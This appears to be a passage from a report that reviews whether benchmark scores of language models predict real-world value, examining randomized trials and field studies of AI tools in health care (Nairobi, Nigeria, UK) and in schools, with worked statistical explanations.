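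Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In the first analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis included size and also rescaled the scores, so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counted for more than one from 50% to 55%. In that analysis, two factors explained 41% and 36%. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the result was almost the same, at 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor. This is a reason to distrust any single figure for the factor's strength, since the figure depends on how the scores are scaled, which few readers would notice.

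Training could also make scores rise together. Developers use much of the same text from the web, and a company that carefully prepares a model for one public benchmark probably prepares it for the others too. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of one another, which is why Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their models.

Even if a general factor remained after all these corrections, it would not show that any model contains a single general mechanism. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests can correlate without one. If a mind has many small, separate abilities and each test uses a large share of them, any two tests will use some of the same abilities, and people with more abilities will do better on both. A language model might likewise have thousands of separate skills, and its "general ability" might be roughly the number it has. A model with many skills could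 still lack one that a new task needs.

### Predicting tasks that nobody has tested

None of this matters much if the general factor predicts well. Insurers use age to predict illness without a theory of ageing, and a hospital could likewise use a model's general score without a theory of what produces it.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) give the best example in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. In the scores of 77 openly available models, one component explained nearly 80% of the variation and rose steadily with training computation within each model family. They also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, taking a series of actions, from ordinary benchmarks and the results of weaker models. But that prediction used several components, and programming ability mattered most, so its success can't be credited to a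 single general score.

Ruan and colleagues also knew how the weaker models had done on the agent tasks. Without such results, nobody can estimate a task's loading or use a general score to predict performance on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one numerical scale even when the models took different tests. Epoch AI publishes a general index and, for each benchmark in its data, the score to expect from a model at a given level. No such estimates exist for a hospital's discharge summaries. The hospital could produce them by testing several models on its summaries, but it could just as easily test the model it wants to buy.

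The alternative is to describe the task. Hernández-Orallo (2016) argued in *AI Evaluation* that specialized systems should be tested on their task and general systems on their abilities, because people will use a general system for problems that are new to it. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* with Hernández-Orallo as senior author, is the most developed version of this idea.

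Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating how much a question requires of, for example, logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. Unlike a general factor, this measure doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

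One small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It correctly answered 90.5% of GSM8K questions, which typically demand level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 1 logical reasoning. It correctly answered 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems, which demand around levels 4 and 5 respectively. Calling both sets tests of mathematical reasoning would hide the difference between them.

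For each model, Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether the model would answer it correctly. The AUROC is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC was 0.84 for familiar kinds of question, 0.81 for tasks missing from the program's training and 0.75 when an entire benchmark was missing.

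The most accurate model in the study, o1, was harder to predict. According to Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The predicted probabilities for o1 were still right on average, to within about two percentage points. The program could therefore estimate how many questions o1 would get right much better than it could identify which ones, but a doctor with one patient needs to know whether o1 is right about that patient.

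The study has little coverage of the abilities that matter most for teaching and bedside medicine. Only about 300 of the questions tested understanding of other people's minds. Zhou and colleagues found that MedCalcBench, a benchmark meant to measure medical calculation, mainly measures whether a model can attend to and search through the information it is given.

### What a high general score allows a buyer to infer

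A high general score is a sensible basis for shortlisting models but much less useful for predicting a particular result. At Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, a score on one benchmark explains 46% of the variation in scores on the other. If models' scores on the second benchmark typically vary by 10 points around the average, a prediction based on the first would typically miss by about 7 points (10 × √(1 − 0.68²) ≈ 7.3). An index that combines many tests should predict somewhat better.

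General scores would probably help a real buyer less than the correlations between tests suggest. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises these correlations, since such models differ on almost any task. A hospital chooses among the few best models available at the time, whose general scores are close together, so which one is best for its task depends largely on the part of performance that general scores don't predict.

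A correlation between test scores also reflects only how models compare with each other, so even the best model may not be good enough to use. Suppose that most models invent a dose in one discharge summary in twenty and the best model does so in one in fifty. A general score might correctly identify the best model, but a hospital still shouldn't let it write summaries unchecked.

A model's performance on one task is a safer guide to its performance on another when the tasks make similar demands. A hospital that has thoroughly tested a model on letters from its heart clinic can reasonably expect similar results with letters from its lung clinic, and a small sample would be enough to check. But the hospital can infer little from those results about how the model would talk to a frightened patient, because that task makes demands that the letters don't.

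A model with a higher general score could even be a worse tutor. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) reports that current models do well at structured tasks such as solving problems but have difficulty applying principles of teaching. It also reports a trade-off between the two, as *MathTutorBench* had. If the trade-off holds among the products a school is considering, the one with the highest mathematics scores may be the worst at helping a pupil who is stuck.

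## Trials and field studies in health care

A hospital can't tell from a model's test scores alone whether using it would make patients better off. To find out, researchers have to give the model to some people and not to others. In a randomized trial, they assign it at random, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. They also name one main result in advance, the primary outcome, so that they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. Recruiting patients, following them up and publishing the results takes a year or more, so even trials published in 2026 often tested GPT-4o or other models from 2024.

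### Members of the public using a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK that tested whether a chatbot helps people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on which of five responses was right for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

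Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. For each answer, participants chose one of the five responses and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

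| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and correctly decided where to go for care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, who used their usual sources, decided correctly about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 45%.

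The transcripts show that information was lost both from participant to model and from model to participant. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time when a participant described it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out something the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

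The model named a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, but the drop from there to the participants' final answers was even larger. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and participants had to choose among them. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

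In one example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues call the two messages very similar, but only the second person had said the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache began. The advice to lie down was wrong even without that detail, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

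The doctors wrote the scenarios for the study, so the models could not have memorized them. The models' 95% score is good evidence that their medical knowledge carried over to new descriptions of common conditions. But finding out what a patient has left out is also a medical skill, and these models were poor at it. The failure was therefore partly due to the models and partly due to participants who ignored a correct suggestion.

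The trial is also limited because its participants were paid £2.25 and were not ill. A person with real gallstones knows where it hurts, though fear and pain could make the conversation go worse. The researchers chose common conditions, and a chatbot might help more with a rare one that people would not think to search for.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

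A chatbot that asks the questions itself might recover some of the lost information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes an early study of this kind, done at one hospital and paid for by Google's parent company. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot took better histories than a nurse or a paper form.

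### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Trained clinicians may be able to give a model the relevant information and recognize a good suggestion. Most patients at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi see clinical officers, who have a three-year qualification instead of a full medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the patient's record to GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a section, then shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns or red for a safety problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

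Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. They call it a quality improvement study, but it was more than observational because Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians at each clinic to get the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

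Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool.

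Some of the apparent errors in the control group may have been good care that nobody wrote down. The physicians rated notes without seeing the patients, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write fuller notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and its staff were among the authors.

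Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, and about 39% answered. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such measures can also be misleading. Patients prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those prescribed only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had received the medicine they wanted. A tool that stopped needless antibiotics could therefore improve care while leading more patients to seek it elsewhere.

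### The cluster-randomized trial

In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a stricter test of the tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The tool used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. The trial was cluster-randomized, meaning that they assigned the 103 clinicians to groups at random and placed each patient in their clinician's group. A clinician who switched between using the tool and working without it would probably have applied what they learned from it to patients seen without it.

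The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported failure without knowing the patient's group. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

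In the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were instead lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment could reverse the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585.

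In an invented example, a clinic where failures are common treats 1,000 patients with the tool, with a treatment failure rate of 3%, and 250 without it, with a rate of 4%. A clinic where failures are rare treats 250 patients with the tool, with a failure rate of 0.8%, and 1,000 without it, with a rate of 1%. The failure rate is lower with the tool at both clinics, but for the two clinics combined it is 2.6% with the tool and 1.6% without it.

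In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the interval includes no effect and slight harm, so Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit was probably modest.

Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000, the odds that a note contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the tool made no clear difference to whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic, or to how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

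### How care can improve while outcomes stay the same

Most patients at a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. In the control group, 98% had no treatment failure within two weeks, although in the earlier study, reviewers had found treatment errors in more than half of such visits. Most of those errors evidently caused no harm that showed up in that time. A needless antibiotic rarely makes a patient come back, and untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke ten years later.

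If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevents were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% fall in errors would cut the failure rate by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%. If errors caused only half of the failures, the rate would fall to about 1.9%. The improvement that Korom and colleagues reported is therefore consistent with a barely visible effect on patients.

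Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts. They rated 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and did not follow the rest. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 72% of the cases.

The number of patients needed to detect a small effect is surprisingly large. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number in each group is roughly

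*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial needs

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000 patients in each group.

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The same formula gives a sample of only about 2,300 patients for that difference. A difference one-fifth as large takes about 32 times as many patients, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

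Both numbers assume that patients' outcomes are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. The trial's planners increased the sample by half to allow for this. With the same increase, detecting a fall to 1.8% would take about 110,000 patients in each group. At 90 patients per clinician, the two groups together would need about 2,400 clinicians, and Penda has little more than 100.

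Running the trial for longer with the same clinicians would not solve the problem. The allowance for clustering is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are. An allowance of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician implies a *ρ* of about 0.0056. At that value, a trial with 100 clinicians cannot provide more information than about 18,000 independent patients would (100 / 0.0056), however many patients each clinician sees.

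If the tool reduced failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial of this size would still produce a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, about 91% of the time, compared with 95% if the tool had no effect. These probabilities are so close that the null result is hardly any evidence against a small benefit. If the tool had halved failures, a null result would have occurred only about 10% of the time, so the trial is strong evidence against a benefit that large.

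Rare harms are just as hard to detect, because only 31 of the patients in the main analysis died or went into hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without. An earlier evaluation, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked for harm in the tool's advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Penda's clinics between July and September 2024, when an older version of the tool was in use. They found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of cases, and more than half of these ended up in the clinician's final notes. In 8.0% of cases, the tool removed a risk from the clinician's own notes.

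Penda's own audit of that version had found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. At a rate of 7.8%, it should have found about eight such cases, so the two groups of reviewers probably defined "harmful" differently. A hospital that reads a supplier's safety figures needs to know who reviewed the cases and what rules they used.

### Care plans judged by doctors who saw the patient

Both Penda studies relied on reviewers who read notes and so couldn't notice symptoms that the clinician missed. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study designed to avoid this problem. It ran from January to May 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 660 patients and 21 community health workers. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then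 examined and treated the same patient independently, so nobody received care based on the model's advice.

The physician later rated the two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, to check whether the plans would have led to the right treatment. Because of a software error, physicians initially always saw the unassisted plan first, so the analysis of their ratings uses only the roughly 450 patients seen after the researchers fixed the error.

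The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, and said it helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and this share was only about one percentage point lower in the revised plans, which could be chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often, by 2.5 percentage points, but included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

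The laboratory results agreed with the physicians. After reading the model's comments, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but they added 27 tests for anaemia, which found one case, and 15 for urinary infection, which also found one. For one patient, the model's advice was to treat only after a positive malaria test, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient did have malaria. The physicians were also an imperfect standard. They failed to order a test for 45 of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia, the same number the health workers had missed on their own.

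Three academic doctors then reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, much as the reviewers in Kenya had done. Abaluck and colleagues had chosen these patients because the on-site physician saw either a serious problem in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans.

| Change after the model's comments | On-site physicians | Academic doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −4 points | −16 points |
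| Plans that risk short-term harm | −5 points | −13 points |
| Plans that risk long-term harm | −7 points | −8 points |

Only the academic doctors' results were statistically significant. The two groups were close on long-term harm and far apart on the other two measures. Much of the gap came from cases of high blood pressure. The model often got health workers to act on high blood pressure, although the researchers' instructions had described this as a low priority, and the academic doctors gave the model more credit for it than the on-site physicians did. The academic doctors may have been right about the future risk, or the on-site physicians may have known that a patient who came in with a painful knee was unlikely to keep taking blood pressure tablets.

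In either case, the same revisions looked much better on paper than they did to the doctors who had met the patients. The error reductions Korom and colleagues found may therefore overstate the improvement in care. The two tools also differed, because Penda had spent months adjusting its alerts and coaching its clinicians, while the Nigerian tool was a prototype. The health workers in Nigeria said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so many of the cases were beyond their training.

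Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plans closer. They filtered out very little of the model's bad advice, although people often cite human oversight as the safeguard against it.

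Missing information explains only a small part of this. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions for tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the health worker's plan further from the physician's.

### Help for physicians

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning, the primary outcome, was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

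In a second trial by Goh's group, published in 2025, 92 physicians had to decide what to do next in a set of cases, such as whether to start a treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Such decisions often have several defensible answers, so the model may help more by listing considerations than by suggesting a different diagnosis.

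Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which an AI system read chest X-rays better on its own than radiologists did, with or without its help. That system was narrow AI, so language models are not the only tools that can do better alone than their users do with them.

Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 questions, saw a model's answer with the documents it cited, and could then change their answers. They became more accurate but also relied on the model when it was wrong. The physicians in Goh's first trial seem to have made the opposite mistake by disregarding good answers. Telling doctors to trust a model more, or to trust it less, can only replace one mistake with the other. They need a way to tell which answers to trust, and the cited documents evidently did not give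 them one.

Researchers have since run randomized trials in specialist medicine, where a general doctor is more likely to lack knowledge that a model can provide. Trials published in 2026 covered complex heart disease (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*), kidney disease (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*) and rare diseases (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*).

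Hospitals also have to consider cost, which examinations do not measure. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes a comparison over 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Extra tests are worth paying for if they find enough disease, but in Nigeria they mostly did not, even though the researchers had instructed the model to avoid low-value tests. The Kenyan trial is more encouraging on cost. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

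### Competence and benefit

A trial can show that a model benefits patients only if someone gives the model the relevant facts and it responds with good advice that differs from what the clinician would have done anyway. The clinician then has to follow that advice, and the change has to affect patients' health in a way the researchers measure. A null result is weak evidence that the model itself is incompetent, because any of these steps could have failed. A good examination score is also weak evidence of benefit to patients, because the examiners supply the facts and nobody has to act on the answer.

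In the first month of Penda's 2025 study, the tool reduced treatment errors by about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the following weeks, the reduction was 13%. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, but the model was GPT-4o throughout, so any real improvement came from the software and the people using it.

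The null results count against some claims. Bean and colleagues provide strong evidence that giving the public a 2024 chatbot did not help them decide where to seek care, and anyone who claims that a newer chatbot does should have to show it with real users. The results from Nigeria also cast doubt on the reliability of the model's suggestions, since over a third of them diverged from the physician's plan.

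These differences also suggest where a better model would help most. A model that asked about the missing symptoms and then gave one clear recommendation could recover much of what the British participants lost. Better advice might also have helped in Nigeria. In Nairobi, the experts already approved of 92% of the red alerts, so a newer model has less room to improve them. Penda might gain more by finding out why its clinicians fully followed only one in five of these alerts.

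## Trials and field studies in education

An AI tool can help patients even if the clinicians who use it learn nothing from it. In schools, the tool also has to help students learn, because they will eventually have to work without it. A student who solves 18 of 20 equations with a chatbot might solve only eight without it the next morning. Researchers can measure learning only by testing students without the tool, which many studies of AI in education never do.

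Researchers usually report the results of these trials in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

### The Stanford review

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, is the broadest recent survey of this evidence. Of the 1,686 papers in its collection, 52 met its standard for showing cause and effect, up from 20 in an earlier review in March 2026. Among the 868 papers added since that review, 201 reported randomized trials or comparisons designed to imitate them, but only 32 met the standard.

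Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to explain material or guide their practice than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently. This contrast comes largely from comparing studies of different students, subjects and tools, so it is less certain than a result from a single good trial. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week report on the review, Schwartz (2026) noted that almost all the favourable findings came with caveats.

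Most of the new studies took place in universities, and only five of those on tools for students were in American schools. The 52 studies also include some of narrow AI. One from 2021 tested automated feedback on essays with about 19,000 students in Brazil. Their scores improved, and adding human graders brought no further gain. The study predates ChatGPT and does not provide evidence about general models.

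### One model, two chatbots

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provided the best-known evidence that performance and learning can move in opposite directions. The trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum.

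In each session, students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor, or without AI. Then they all took a test without help. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* compares the results with those of the students who had no AI.

| | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
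| Guarded tutor | 127% more | No difference |

If students without AI had solved 30 of 100 practice problems, those with the ordinary chatbot would have solved about 44 and those with the tutor about 68. A teacher who saw only these scores would have thought both chatbots were very successful.

Both chatbots used the same model, so the difference in harm can't be due to the model. The guarded tutor had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and teachers supplied guidance for those hints. This design removed most of the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those who practised on their own. Students took the test at the end of the same session, so the trial didn't measure how long the harm lasted.

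Students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. A school that judges a tool by asking students whether it helped could also overestimate how much they learned.

### Studying with ChatGPT or having it write

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the students could use GPT-4o or any other AI tool. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others. A week later, they still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher.

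The tests were short. The immediate one had five questions, and the gain on it was about a third of a question per student. But the design rules out several other explanations for the gain, since nobody had adapted the chatbot for teaching, no teacher guided the students, and both groups spent the same average time learning. The gain therefore came from access to the chatbot and from how students chose to use it.

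Those choices may explain much of the difference from the Turkish trial. Of the students who used AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it write for them and 27% did both. The students who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but when they wrote without AI a week later, they did no better than the control group. This is weak evidence, because the 9% were probably about seven people, and they chose to use AI that way and may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

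Walker and colleagues describe a smaller trial in Brazil in which 85 business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later, one of the longest follow-ups in this field. The students who used ChatGPT scored lower, but they had also spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. They may have scored lower because they learned less per hour with ChatGPT or because they studied for less time, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

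The measured benefit of a chatbot also depends on the activity it is compared with. In a trial with 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered more than those who only discussed it with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

### Lesson design and extra hours

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes in a Harvard physics course. The 194 students took two lessons. For one lesson, half of them used the tutor at home while the rest attended class, and for the other lesson they swapped. The median gain on a test straight after the lesson was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically spent less time with the tutor than in class.

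The comparison was demanding because the class used active learning, in which students work on problems together and get feedback, rather than an ordinary lecture. But the lecturers had also put a lot of their own teaching into the tutor. KQED reports that students worked on the same activities in both settings and that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. The model added the ability to give each student that feedback when they needed it.

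Students at home could also work at their own pace, as they could have with a printed worksheet containing the same notes. The trial didn't compare the tutor with such a worksheet, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on the language model. Kestin told KQED that the tutor should not replace in-person teaching.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a World Bank programme in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in 2024, students aged about 15 stayed after school twice a week to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs, and teachers gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task. At the end, students who had won a place by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who had not.

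That figure includes questions about AI and digital skills, which the other students had little reason to know. The gain in English alone was about 0.24. It was 0.21 on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work, so the improvement was not limited to the researchers' test.

The programme offered 18 hours of extra English. Students attended 72% of it on average, or about 13 hours, and the control group received no extra English. The trial is therefore good evidence for an after-school programme that combines a chatbot with trained teachers, prepared prompts and a partner to work with. It can't show how much students would have gained from the same teachers and hours without the chatbot.

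Many students also missed the final test. Only 64% of those offered a place and 50% of the control group took it. If weaker students in the programme were more likely to stay away, the estimated gain would be too large. De Simone and colleagues tested for this, and the effect stayed positive under their corrections. The effect was less secure when they left out the largest school, which halved the estimate to 0.16.

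They also describe the gain as equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which is possible only because students there normally gain about 0.2 standard deviations a year or less. The projection that a full year of the programme would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations is much more doubtful, because it relies on the untested assumption that later hours would help as much as early ones.

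A trial in Sierra Leone reduced the problem of extra time. Walker and colleagues report that teachers of 1,423 pupils used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, while other classes had their usual lessons. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. But the lessons also changed in other ways. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher set, then discussed the work as a class. Some of the researchers worked for Google. As in Nigeria, pupils who were already doing well gained the most, so such a programme might raise the average but widen the gap.

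### AI beside a human tutor, and alone

Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford, uses an AI model to suggest what a human tutor might say next in an online mathematics session. In a two-month trial, Rose Wang and colleagues randomly gave it to some of 900 tutors, who taught 1,800 students from low-income American schools. Students whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. Both groups had human tutors, so the gain came from the suggestions and how tutors used them. A short test at the end of the lesson measured mastery, but not what students remembered later.

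Giving teachers a chatbot doesn't always help their students. In a 2026 trial in Turkey, 193 teachers either received a GPT-4o assistant for a term or worked as usual. Those with the assistant used it mainly to generate teaching materials, which they hardly changed. Average exam scores stayed the same, but students' motivation and confidence fell, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Scores fell among students of the weaker teachers, the reverse of the pattern with Tutor CoPilot. A plausible explanation, which neither trial tested, is that weak teachers may skip the thinking a good worksheet needs if an assistant writes it for them, while a tutor who is offered a better question during a lesson still does the teaching.

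*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a study in British classrooms of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When pupils got a question wrong, they received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote every message. In others, LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching, drafted each message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

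| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Gets any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Gets the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils answered that question before getting any help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. This interval includes zero, although the LearnLM team call the advantage clear. The lead over pre-written hints is much more certain.

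Even the clearer result is about a model working with a qualified teacher who checked every draft. Tutors sent 74% of the drafts unchanged, and the team found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Eedi had also given the model the pupil's answer and the misconception that probably caused it. Finding the misconception is a large part of a tutor's job, as the example of 52 − 17 showed, and the platform had already done it. The trial lasted seven weeks, but the same pupil could have a human tutor in one chat and LearnLM in the next, so it measured the effect of single chats rather than of weeks with one kind of tutor.

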